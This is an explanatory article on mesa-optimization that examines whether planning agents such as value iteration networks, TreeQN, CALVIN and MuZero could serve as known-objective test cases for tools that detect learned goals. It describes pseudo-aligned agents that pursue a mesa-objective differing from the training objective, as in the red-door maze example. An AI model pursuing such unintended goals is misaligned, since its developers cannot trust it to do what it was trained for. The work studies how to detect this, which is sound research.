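# Agents with built-in planners and learned reward models as test cases for mesa-optimization

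## What a mesa-optimizer is, and why an agent with a built-in planner might stand in for one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward from its surroundings. Some agents also plan, using a procedure written by their designers. The procedure tries out actions in a model of the surroundings and scores the results, and the agent learns both the model and the scores through training. Examples include value iteration networks (2016), MuZero, which plays board games and Atari video games, and Dreamer, which learns from sequences generated by its own model.

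AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. They worry that training may produce a mesa-optimizer, a neural network that searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one its developers trained it on. A tool meant to find hidden goals would be much easier to test on a network whose goal the testers already knew. In an agent with a built-in planner, testers know where the goal enters the planner, though it is less clear whether what enters there should be called a goal.

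### Reward, return and planning

Researchers usually model such tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). In *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016), an MDP has states $s$, actions $a$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In one of the paper's tasks, the states are the squares of a grid and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. The environment reward, the number the task gives the agent at each step, is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other move.

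A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A good policy earns a high return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the goal is four moves away, the agent gets a reward of −0.01 on each of the first three moves and 1 on the fourth, for a return of about 0.70. A six-move route has a return of about 0.55, so an agent that maximizes return takes the shorter route.

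The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state $s$ is the agent's expected return if it starts there and follows policy $\pi$. In practice the agent has only a learned estimate of this quantity, which practitioners also call the value function. The related quantity $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

Planning means working out good actions from $R$ and $P$ without trying them in the world. The classic method, value iteration, starts from any guess at the values and repeats two steps:

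$$Q_n(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s'), \qquad V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a Q_n(s,a).$$

Each round carries information about reward one step further back from where the agent would collect it. The values converge to the best attainable ones, and the agent then picks the action with the highest $Q$. This requires the agent to have $R$ and $P$. If it doesn't, it can learn a policy or value function directly from experience (model-free learning), or it can learn a world model, which predicts what follows from an action, and plan with that. Many world models operate on a latent state, a vector encoding the agent's situation, instead of on images of the screen.

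### Objectives that training never sees

The term mesa-optimizer comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on how a system works internally, so good results alone do not make it an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

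Training a network already involves one optimizer. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters step by step, searches for parameters that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call its selection criterion the base objective; in reinforcement learning this is generally the expected return. If the resulting network itself searches among options, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two as a pair of nested maximizations, on the simplifying assumption that the network finds the best policy for its objective:

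$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \text{where } \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce. Training picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. It scores only the policy, not the mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$, so it can select any mesa-objective that produces good behavior on the training tasks.

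Hubinger and colleagues use a maze as a toy example. An agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. Suppose the trained agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it goes to a blue door, they call it robustly aligned, because its mesa-objective still matches the base objective in new surroundings. If it navigates competently to a red object, it is pseudo-aligned, because the two objectives matched only on the training data. It might also fail to navigate competently at all, which is an ordinary failure to generalize. Closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective is the inner alignment problem. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers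 want.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still explains inner alignment in nearly the same terms and points out that the problem can arise in any flexible model trained with gradient descent, including next-word predictors.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioral objective, the objective that an ideal observer would infer from the agent's behavior alone. Formally, it is what would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from actions to a reward function that would explain them. Every object has a behavioral objective, but it isn't always informative. For example, the bottle cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap.

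### Why detection tools have no answer key

An agent's objective often can't be inferred from its behavior alone. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight behave identically there. To tell them apart, a tester has to find a situation in which the two objectives conflict, or examine the agents' internals.

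Inspecting a network's internals is also difficult. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that it would be hard to evaluate whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because neural networks are hard to interpret and "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. Nobody knows whether an ordinary trained network searches, let alone what it searches for. If a tool reports that the network seeks red things, nobody can check whether the report is correct.

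The best attempt to get round this with a learned planner took a lot of work. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network was trained model-free and had no built-in planner. They inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state by hand and found 59 that hold the planned route of a box or the agent, but left 21 others unlabeled. Wiping what the 59 carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that don't hold routes. They also traced how the weights extend a route forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and how a dead end cancels the steps that led to it.

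Earlier work on the same network had used probes, simple classifiers that predict the plan from the network's activations. The probes predicted well, but they relied partly on channels that only correlate with the plan. Experimenters who tried to steer the agent's own movement succeeded in 20.7% of cases when they intervened through the probes and in 53.2% when they used the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified. Only detailed reverse-engineering revealed that the probes, despite their accuracy, described the mechanism poorly.

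Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. The evidence that it plans is strong, but the evidence about its objective is weaker. They argue that the channel activations resemble a value function, since targets add positive activation and obstacles add negative activation. But the training reward subtracts 0.1 per step, and that penalty doesn't appear in these values. The network still favors short routes, because a short route links box and target sooner and so tends to win the competition between routes. The values alone would therefore suggest that the agent is indifferent to distance, while its play would suggest that it isn't. Whether a preference for short routes belongs to its objective depends on what one counts as part of the objective, and there is no independent record to check against. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved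 whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

### Optimizers by design

A built-in planner removes half of this uncertainty, because the testers know that somebody wrote a search procedure into the network. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) distinguishes such networks, whose structure explicitly resembles a planner, from networks like the Sokoban player, in which planning arises implicitly. Value iteration networks and TreeQN are examples of the explicit kind.

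Hubinger and colleagues themselves reached for such systems when they wanted to show what a neural network optimizer might look like. Their main illustration is TreeQN, an agent by Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*. TreeQN encodes the current observation as a latent state $z$. For each action it then predicts a next latent state $z'$ and an immediate reward $\hat r$, and it repeats this to a fixed depth, which produces a small tree of possible futures. A learned value function $V$ scores the states in the tree, and the scores travel back to the root. In the simplest case, a tree of depth one, this gives

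$$Q(z,a) = \hat r(z,a) + \gamma V(z').$$

Hubinger and colleagues call this agent an optimizer "by design". They suggest that an ordinary deep Q-network, which estimates $Q$ without a built-in tree, could conceivably learn a similar algorithm if it were expressive enough, but they did not test this experimentally. The Sokoban network partly supports their conjecture. Model-free training did produce a planner, though one that extends routes from both ends and looks little like a tree of predicted rewards.

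Designing a tree search into a network does not guarantee that the trained network will use it as one. Farquhar and colleagues inspected their trained agents and found that the agents often did not go on to take the actions on the highest-scored branch of the tree. TreeQN replans at every step, so a change of course proves little by itself. Still, they concluded that the agents use the tree's computation in whatever way improves the action values, and that the learned trees are of limited use for interpretation.

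The second example is the system in *Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018). It encodes an image of the current scene and an image of the goal as latent vectors, then starts from a random sequence of actions. It predicts the final state those actions would lead to, measures the squared distance between that state and the goal in latent space, and adjusts the actions by gradient descent to reduce the distance. After several rounds, it outputs the plan.

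The training signal comes from expert demonstrations. Training adjusts the encoder and the world model so that the finished plan matches the expert's actions. The network is never given the distance between two scenes, so it has to learn a measure of distance that makes its planner produce expert-like actions. Srinivas and colleagues then used this measure as the only reward for training other simulated robots. In one case, they took the measure from a planner trained on a simple point robot and used it to train a four-legged "ant". The robots learned substantially better with this reward than with the alternatives. The inner objective was therefore useful outside the planner it was trained with, which no one has shown for the values in the Sokoban network.

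### What a stand-in would need

In a strict mesa-optimizer, training produces the search as well as the objective. In TreeQN and Universal Planning Networks, a programmer wrote the search, so we can't use these systems to test whether a tool detects that a network is searching. We might still use them to test whether the tool can identify what the network is searching for. An agent should meet three conditions to serve that purpose.

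Testers must be able to query the agent's objective for a given situation and get numbers back, or they have no known answers to check a tool against. The objective must also drive the agent's actions, because a reward estimate that the agent ignores is not its objective, however easy it is to read. Finally, training, rather than a programmer, must have set the objective's content. Testers could check a tool on an agent with a hand-written goal, but they would learn nothing about how training produces goals, which is where the red-door problem arises.

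The table shows how well three kinds of agent appear to meet each condition. The entries are first impressions based on the architectures, and each leaves open something that needs experimental testing.

| Agent | Readable objective? | Does it drive the actions? | Did training set its content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | Yes, as an array of numbers over the planner's states. Do they mean reward? | Probably: it plans before every action, but a further trained layer turns the plan into an action. How much does that layer change? | Yes, through the actions alone |
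| MuZero | Yes, as a predicted reward for each imagined step, next to a learned value | In part: the search also uses a learned value and a policy prior, a network that proposes actions. Which one decides? | In part: training fits it to rewards that the task supplies |
| Dreamer | Yes, as a reward predicted from the latent state | Perhaps only during training, if a learned policy then acts alone. Does that policy still follow the predicted reward? | In part, as in MuZero |

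MuZero's middle entry is a worry. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, found that the trained agent performed well on Atari games even when it chose its moves from the policy network alone, without search. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. If so, the predicted reward helped shape the policy during training, but the trained policy can choose moves without it.

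### Reward heads and latent reward maps

The last column of the table includes two different kinds of learned reward. MuZero has a reward head, a network output that training fits to the rewards observed in the environment. If the head predicts 0.3 where the environment gave 1, the training loss includes a term for that error, and gradient descent pushes the prediction toward 1. The original value iteration network has a latent reward map, an array that the built-in planner treats as reward but for which training has no reward labels. The loss either compares the agent's actions with an expert's or depends on how much reward those actions earn, so training adjusts the map only to improve the actions. Tamar and colleagues say that the rewards in the planner are "not necessarily the true rewards" of the task.

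The latent reward map matches the nested formula of Hubinger and colleagues almost term by term. The planner maximizes something stored in the parameters, and training evaluates only the resulting policy. A reward head doesn't fit the formula, because its training evaluates and corrects the inner objective directly. Hubinger and colleagues saw this as a possible safety measure. They argue that a model trained to predict the base objective will face pressure to predict well even where a bad prediction would have led to a good policy, but that the learned objective remains underdetermined away from the training data.

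Suppose a planning agent with a reward head is trained in a maze where all doors are red. The head could learn to output 1 at doors or at red things, since the labels fit both rules. In the maze with blue doors, it may then predict 1 at a red vase, and the planner will steer the agent toward the vase. The agent now behaves just as a pseudo-aligned agent would, but the fault is first of all a prediction error. The head predicts a reward of 1 where the environment gives 0, so the error can be measured in units of reward, and a few labeled visits to vases would train it away.

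If the agent instead has a latent reward map, training may still produce high values at doors or at red squares. It may also produce high values along the corridor that leads to the door, or a pattern that compensates for a flaw in the world model, as long as the agent walks the right way. None of these is an error under the training objective, which scores only the agent's actions. A map that favors red squares is close to a mesa-objective as defined in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), because training did not specify it and the planner uses it to choose actions.

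TreeQN shows that the two are ends of a scale. Farquhar and colleagues could add a penalty for wrong reward predictions, with an adjustable weight $\eta_r$. At $\eta_r = 0$ training constrains only the total $Q$, so in the depth-one formula one can add any constant $c$ to every predicted reward and subtract $c/\gamma$ from every value without changing the loss. The target for $Q$ does include observed rewards, so even then TreeQN is less free than a map learned from expert actions. With a positive weight, the reward output becomes a reward head. On the Atari game Seaquest, an intermediate weight gave better scores than a weight of zero, and Farquhar and colleagues kept $\eta_r = 1$ for their later experiments.

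Both kinds of reward model have drawbacks for building an answer key. A reward head is easy to compare with the environment's reward because it is trained on labels, but those labels leave little room for a different objective to emerge in training. A latent reward map leaves more room, but its values have no fixed units. Doubling them all leaves the planner's ranking of actions unchanged, so a map can differ from the environment's reward on every square and still lead the agent along the same path.

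## Value iteration networks: a reward map learned without reward labels

A value iteration network is the simplest agent with a latent reward map. Tamar and colleagues designed it to find routes across maps it had not seen in training. The network assigns a reward to every square of a new map, plans over those rewards and takes one step. Training corrects only the step, so the rewards can take any values that lead to good steps.

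### From a map to a move

Tamar and colleagues work with two MDPs, the task itself and one that exists only inside the network, which has its own states, rewards $\bar R$ and transitions $\bar P$. They assume that some inner MDP has a best plan that is useful in the task, and they use training to find it. Its rewards and transitions don't have to match the task's. On a grid with obstacles, its best plan only has to avoid the obstacles and end at the goal.

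In their main experiment, the network gets from an image of the grid to a move in five steps:

1. A small convolutional network, which slides the same filters over every part of an image, reads where the obstacles and the goal are. It outputs the reward map $\bar R$, one number per square.
2. For each square, the planner computes several weighted sums of the rewards and current values in the 3×3 block around it. Each sum plays the part of $Q$ for one action.
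3. The planner keeps the largest sum on each square as that square's new value. This is a form of max-pooling, a standard operation in image networks.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 $K$ times, so that information about the goal can reach every square. $K$ is 10 for 8×8 grids, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28.
5. The network picks out the sums for the agent's own square, which Tamar and colleagues call attention, and a final layer turns them into probabilities for the eight possible moves.

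Steps 2 and 3 follow the pattern of ordinary value iteration:

$$\bar Q_n(i,a) = \sum_{j} \left( w^R_{a,\,j-i}\, \bar R(j) + w^V_{a,\,j-i}\, \bar V_n(j) \right), \qquad \bar V_{n+1}(i) = \max_a \bar Q_n(i,a).$$

Here $j$ runs over square $i$ and its eight neighbors. The learned weights $w^V$ replace $\gamma P$, the discounted transition probabilities, and $w^R$ determines how much each nearby reward counts. Both sets of weights are the same on every square.

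Because gradients can pass through all these operations, training can work backwards from a wrong move to the reward map. The gradient passes from the final layer to the sums on the agent's square, then back through the $K$ rounds of planning, following only the largest sum at each maximum. It finally reaches the filters that produced $\bar R$, and training adjusts them.

A tester has to read the reward map together with the weights that use it. The planner in this experiment has ten action channels for eight moves, no label ties a channel to a move, and the final layer mixes the channels. The weights $w^R$ can also take either sign. Flipping the sign of every reward and every $w^R$ leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that a high number on the map marks a place the agent heads for.

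The plan does drive the actions here, because the final layer receives only the planner's output. This isn't true of another value iteration network that Tamar and colleagues built, which follows links on a version of Wikipedia for schools to find the page that matches a query. It adds the planner's output to that of an ordinary network, which reacts to the current page. Starting from the root page, the combined network completed 1,030 of 2,000 queries, and the ordinary network alone completed 1,025, so a tester who read this agent's reward map would learn little about most of its choices in those searches. The planner helped more from random starting pages, where the combined network succeeded in 346 of 4,000 attempts and the ordinary network in 304.

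### A corridor worked by hand

Take a corridor of four cells. Cell 1 is a hole, cells 2 and 3 are plain floor, and cell 4 is the goal. The agent can move left or right, and each move earns the reward of the cell it enters. Suppose the reward map is

$$\bar R = (-1,\; 0,\; 0,\; 1)$$

and $\gamma = 0.9$. To keep the sums short, let each action channel stand for one move and let the plan end at the goal, so that the value of cell 4 stays at 0. The transitions are otherwise the same everywhere, so in the planner's model the agent can climb out of the hole. Moving left from cell 1 leaves it in place.

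All values start at 0. In the first round, only cell 3 gets a positive value, because a move right from there earns 1. In the second round, moving right from cell 2 scores $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. In the third, moving right from cell 1 scores $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

| Round | Value of cell 1 (hole) | Value of cell 2 | Value of cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
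| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

After three rounds, moving right scores best in every cell. In cell 2 it scores 0.9, while moving left scores −1.

Now change the hole's reward from −1 to −0.1. Every number in the table stays the same, because the best plan never enters the hole. Moving left from cell 2 now scores −0.1, which is still far below 0.9. The two maps produce the same values and the same moves, so a demonstrator who always walks right gives no reason to prefer either. (The gap between the scores does affect how confidently the network chooses, but the final layer can stretch or shrink it.)

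The two maps lead to different behavior in another layout, where the hole lies directly between the agent and the goal and there is a row of floor above. The agent can cross the hole in two moves or walk around it in four. The detour is worth $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ under both maps. If the network gives a hole the same reward wherever it lies, the straight route is worth $-1 + 0.9 = -0.1$ under the first map and $-0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8$ under the second, so an agent with the first map takes the detour and an agent with the second crosses the hole.

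The corridor also shows how loosely the training signal is connected to any one reward. In cell 2, the gap between the scores for right and left, written in terms of the original map's entries, is

$$\bar Q(2,\text{right}) - \bar Q(2,\text{left}) = 0.9\,\bar R_4 + 0.19\,\bar R_3 - 0.9\,\bar R_2 - \bar R_1.$$

If the demonstrator moves right, training widens this gap. It raises the reward of the goal and lowers that of the hole, as it should. It also raises the reward of cell 3 and lowers that of cell 2, although both are plain floor, because a plan that starts by going left has to come back through cell 2. A single demonstrated move changes all four entries, in proportions that depend on the routes the planner considers.

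### Which reward should the map match?

Tamar and colleagues trained their main networks by imitation. They generated 5,000 random grids, computed seven shortest paths on each, and penalized the network whenever it gave low probability to the move on the shortest path. The base objective is to match the demonstrator. Training used no environment reward, so the learned reward map can't be compared with one.

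The natural substitute is the reward that the demonstrator maximizes. That reward would be unknown for human demonstrators, but here the demonstrator is an algorithm with a written cost function. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques (2021) generated demonstrations with the standard search algorithm A*. On flat grids, the cost of each move was its length. In a 3D maze simulator, each move had a cost of 1, plus a penalty near obstacles to keep paths clear of the walls. The task has no such penalty and counts an attempt as a success if the agent reaches the target. A learned map that penalizes squares beside walls would therefore match the demonstrator's reward but not the task's.

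Walls cause a further problem. The search algorithm rules out moves through them, but no finite number in a reward map is equivalent to a prohibition. Any sufficiently low number will work, but how low it must be depends on the layout, as the corridor shows.

Tamar and colleagues also trained value iteration networks by reinforcement learning, which gives a cleaner comparison. They used the task from the first section, with +1 for the goal, −1 for a hole and −0.01 for any other move. The reward map again had no labels. The value iteration networks reached the goal on 90.9% of unseen 8×8 grids and 82.5% of 16×16 grids, compared with 86.9% and 33.1% for ordinary convolutional networks. Unfortunately, the only reward map Tamar and colleagues show comes from the imitation experiments.

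### What the displayed map looks like

That map is strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal, and a slightly negative constant everywhere else. The values computed from it rise along routes around the obstacles toward the goal, where they peak. The map roughly matches the reward used in the reinforcement-learning version of the task, which was never given to this network.

This is encouraging, but it is one picture of one layout, without a numerical comparison. The architecture also limited what the map could look like. Two stacked layers of 3×3 filters produce the map, so each entry can depend only on the 5×5 block of squares around it. Such a network can't highlight a whole route to a distant goal, because it has to give similar numbers to squares with similar surroundings, and most squares of open floor look alike. A larger reward network could produce a wider range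 of maps, including odd ones.

The plans worked very well on grids with scattered obstacles. The table gives the share of unseen grids on which each imitation-trained network reached the goal without hitting anything. Neither comparison network contains a planner, though the fully convolutional network's first layer spans the whole grid.

| Grid | Value iteration network | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
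|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest grids, the fully convolutional network predicted the expert's individual moves slightly better than the value iteration network, with an error of 0.09 against 0.11, but completed far fewer routes. Tamar and colleagues infer that the planner makes its errors in less important parts of the route. This result supports the claim that the value iteration network plans, but success rates can't establish that it plans by value iteration. It still solved 95.6% of 16×16 grids when Tamar and colleagues let each of the $K$ rounds learn its own weights, so that the rounds no longer repeated a single update.

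A harder experiment used photographs of Mars. The network had to avoid slopes of 10 degrees or more, but it received only an overhead image and the goal's location, with no elevation data. It reached the goal in 84.8% of cases, while a planner whose obstacle detector was trained on the true slopes reached it in 90.3%. The map learned from routes alone must therefore carry a good deal of information about steepness. A tester could check this square by square against the elevation data, but Tamar and colleagues measured only the routes.

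### Walls inside the reward map

The planner uses the same transitions on every square, so it cannot directly represent that a wall blocks movement. Tamar and colleagues note in a footnote that the network still learned successful routes "by appropriately shaping the reward." A low reward on a wall square therefore makes up for the planner's missing information about movement, and a tester would be wrong to interpret it as a dislike of walls.

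The substitute works less well in mazes, where routes are long and dead ends are common. Ishida and Henriques reproduced the near-perfect results on the original kind of grid, then trained a value iteration network on 4,000 mazes. In 24.6% of states, the network scored at least one move into a wall as high as or higher than a valid move. Their own planner, CALVIN (Collision Avoidance Long-term Value Iteration Network), did so in 1.6% of states.

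They call 24.6% an unacceptably high chance of collisions. That figure can overstate the risk, since a network can rank a wall above a pointless backward step and still choose a legal move. But the other results were also poor. The network often got stuck on a local peak in its own values and stopped moving. It reached the target in 75.6% of unseen mazes, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across three training runs, while CALVIN reached it in 99.0%.

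CALVIN takes the walls out of the reward map and gives them a place of their own. It learns an estimate $\hat A(s,a)$, between 0 and 1, of whether action $a$ is possible in state $s$. A separate motion model $\hat P$ describes where the agent goes if the action is possible. For ordinary moves, the planner then computes

$$R(s,a) = \big(1 - \hat A(s,a)\big)\,\hat R_F + \hat A(s,a) \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'-s \mid a)\, \hat R(a, s'-s),$$

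$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \hat A(s,a) \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'-s \mid a)\, V(s').$$

$\hat R_F$ is a single learned reward for attempting an impossible action. If $\hat A = 0$, the action's value is $\hat R_F$, and the value of states beyond the wall isn't added to it. If $\hat A = 1$, the formula reduces to ordinary value iteration. CALVIN also has a "done" action that the agent must choose at the target, so its planner, unlike the original network, can represent the end of the task.

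These changes make the parts easier to interpret. A wall appears as a low $\hat A$ instead of a low reward. The same motion model applies to rewards and values, and it consists of probabilities, so the signs of the map and the weights can no longer both be flipped. CALVIN can also penalize a particular action, whereas the original network can only penalize a square, whichever way the agent enters it.

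The extra structure was not enough by itself. Ishida and Henriques added one loss that fits the motion model to the movements in the demonstrations and another that fits the availability estimates to the expert's choices. In mazes that the agent had to explore as it went, CALVIN succeeded 92.2% of the time with both losses, 84.1% without the availability loss and 8.3% without the motion loss. Its reward is easier to read largely because the other parts of the planner are trained with labels. The availability labels are imperfect because they record what the expert did, so a legal move that the expert never makes in a certain kind of place may look much like an illegal one.

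Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues had already argued in *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) that penalizing a planner for entering a wall is a poor substitute for making the wall impassable. On grids of a fixed size, the longest detour has a known length, so training can find a penalty large enough to outweigh it. On larger grids the detours get longer, and at some point the planner routes through the wall instead.

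Even an exact copy of the environment's reward can fail in this way. With the rewards of +1, −1 and −0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, suppose the planner's model lets the agent cross a hole on a two-move route to the goal. The plan through the hole is worth −0.01. A 70-move detour is worth slightly more and a 71-move detour slightly less, so the agent walks into the hole if the grid is large enough to force the longer detour. The error is in the transition model, not the reward map, but this agent would need a map that exaggerates the penalty to behave well. A mismatch between a latent reward map and the environment's reward is therefore not evidence, on its own, that the agent has a different goal.

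The measurements fit this account but don't prove it. Nardelli and colleagues trained value iteration networks by reinforcement learning and found success rates of 63.6% on 16×16 grids from the original test set, 15.6% on 32×32 grids and 4.0% on 64×64 grids. A variant that spreads only positive rewards, and must represent obstacles as squares that block their spread, scored 100% on all three sizes. But the original network did badly even on the smallest grids, where detours are short, so it probably had trouble learning as well as trouble with long detours.

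### High rewards for unexplored cells

CALVIN's reward can still differ from the task's. In some of Ishida and Henriques's experiments, the agent sees only its surroundings and has to search for the target. The reward maps they display have high values across unexplored regions until the target comes into view, when a single peak around the target replaces them. The task gives no reward for exploring, but assigning reward to unseen places leads the agent to search them, which matches the demonstrated behavior while the target is out of sight.

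According to Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, the training loss skips moves from unexplored cells, since no one could infer the right move there. So the high rewards on those cells probably arose through their effect on moves from other cells.

The high rewards in unexplored areas may mean that the agent has learned to value exploration, a goal that the task doesn't contain. Or they may reflect a guess that the target could be there. In one of the displayed runs, the reward shown for each cell is the reward for choosing "done" in it, which would sensibly be high wherever the target might be. The map shows only expected reward, which combines beliefs about the world with preferences over outcomes. To separate the two, a tester could show the agent an unexplored region that clearly can't contain the target and see whether the high rewards remain.

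### Planners with tighter and looser ties to reward

TreeQN, the tree-building agent from the first section, ties its rewards to the environment more closely than a value iteration network does. For each action, it adds a learned change to the latent state and rescales the result to length 1, so that the vectors neither grow nor shrink as the tree gets deeper. To pass scores back up the tree, Farquhar and colleagues use a softened maximum,

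$$b(x) = \sum_i x_i \,\text{softmax}(x)_i,$$

which gives most weight to the best branch and some to the others. A strict maximum would send gradients down the best branch only.

Training fits the $Q$ values at the root to as many as five observed rewards plus an estimate of the return that follows them. Without the optional loss on reward predictions, this constrains only the total, not the separate rewards. Farquhar and colleagues also tried fitting the predicted latent states to the encodings of the screens that followed, but this did not improve performance. A reward output can therefore be trained on labels even though the latent states it depends on correspond poorly to any real future.

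ATreeC uses the same tree as TreeQN but turns the $Q$ values into action probabilities and trains them as a policy, while a separate critic estimates the return. Without the loss on reward predictions, the tree's training depends only on these probabilities, so nothing keeps its rewards in the environment's units. ATreeC and TreeQN have almost the same architecture, but in this respect ATreeC is closer to a value iteration network, because the meaning of a learned reward also depends on the loss.

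Two earlier systems, the Predictron and Value Prediction Networks, learn models by reducing the error in predicted values, as MuZero later does. Farquhar and colleagues explain that the Predictron only evaluates a given policy and doesn't choose actions, so it has no behavior of its own to test an objective against. Value Prediction Networks choose actions by searching a tree, but during training they compute value estimates along single sequences of actions that the agent took, not through the tree. Gradient descent therefore has less opportunity than in a value iteration network to adjust the predicted rewards to suit the planner.

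Gated Path Planning Networks replace the maximum in value iteration with an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep and what to overwrite at each round. According to Ishida and Henriques, this network has no explicit reward map. It beat the value iteration network in their fully visible mazes, with a success rate of 91.3% against 75.6%. But it would be of little use as an answer key, because testers don't know where its objective is.

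The robot navigation system in *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (Gupta, Tolani and colleagues, 2017) lies somewhere between the two. It connects a planner based on value iteration to a network that builds a map from the robot's camera images. The map has no labels either, and the system can store in it whatever helps the planner. In simulated buildings it had not seen before, the system reached 80.0% of target locations using color images, compared with 69.5% for an LSTM without a planner. The planner's input is a map with several channels, which may mix free space with guesses about unseen rooms, so it is harder to tell which numbers represent the goal.

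An agent can also plan over a reward map learned with reward labels. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) describes an agent that moves between the nodes of a graph and has a model that predicts the probability of reward. The agent builds its reward map by averaging those predictions over recent visits to each node. For example, if the model predicted reward with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three visits to a node, the map's entry for that node would be 0.4. A softened form of value iteration then spreads these rewards over the connections the agent has observed, and in its reward-driven mode the agent moves to the neighboring node with the highest value. Each map entry is a probability, so a tester can check it by counting how often visits to the node bring a reward.

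## MuZero: tree search over predicted rewards and values

MuZero has a reward head, so a tester can compare the rewards it predicts with the rewards a game gives. Schrittwieser and colleagues built it at DeepMind as a successor to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching through future positions. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game for this search, whereas MuZero searches with a model it learns from experience. It matched AlphaZero at all three games. On 57 Atari games, its median lead over random play was about 20 times that of human testers.

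MuZero's search uses a learned value and a policy prior as well as the predicted rewards. In the board games, training doesn't fit the reward head.

### Three learned functions

MuZero's model has three parts, all neural networks:

- The representation function $h$ encodes recent observations as a latent state, $s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$. In Atari it reads the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions.
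- The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$. The reward output is the reward head.
- The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a policy prior and a value: $\mathbf p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps. To find the reward the agent predicts for a move, a tester encodes the current screen with $h$ and runs $g$ once with that move. For a move five steps ahead, the tester runs $g$ five times, feeding the latent state from each run into the next, without encoding another screen.

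In Atari the reward head doesn't output a reward directly. It outputs probabilities for the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300, and their mean is a compressed version of the reward,

$$\sigma(x) = \text{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1 + 0.001\,x\right).$$

A reward of 100, for example, becomes about 9.15. MuZero's code reverses the compression before the search uses the reward, so a tester can read rewards in the game's points. But training measures errors on the compressed scale, so a one-point error on a reward of 100 counts for much less than a one-point error on a reward of 1.

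### One search, step by step

Before choosing a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that mostly explores the moves that look best so far. The root is the latent state of the current position, and each branch is an action. For each branch, the tree stores the number of visits $N$, the mean return $Q$, the prior probability $P$, and the reward and next state that $g$ predicts. The search expands the tree by running 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari.

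A simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. In each state it selects the action with the highest score,

$$\bar Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad c = 1.25 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + 19{,}653}{19{,}652}.$$

$\bar Q$ is $Q$ rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The other term is a bonus for actions that the prior favors and the search has seldom tried. The factor $c$ hardly changes, reaching only 1.29 after 800 visits.

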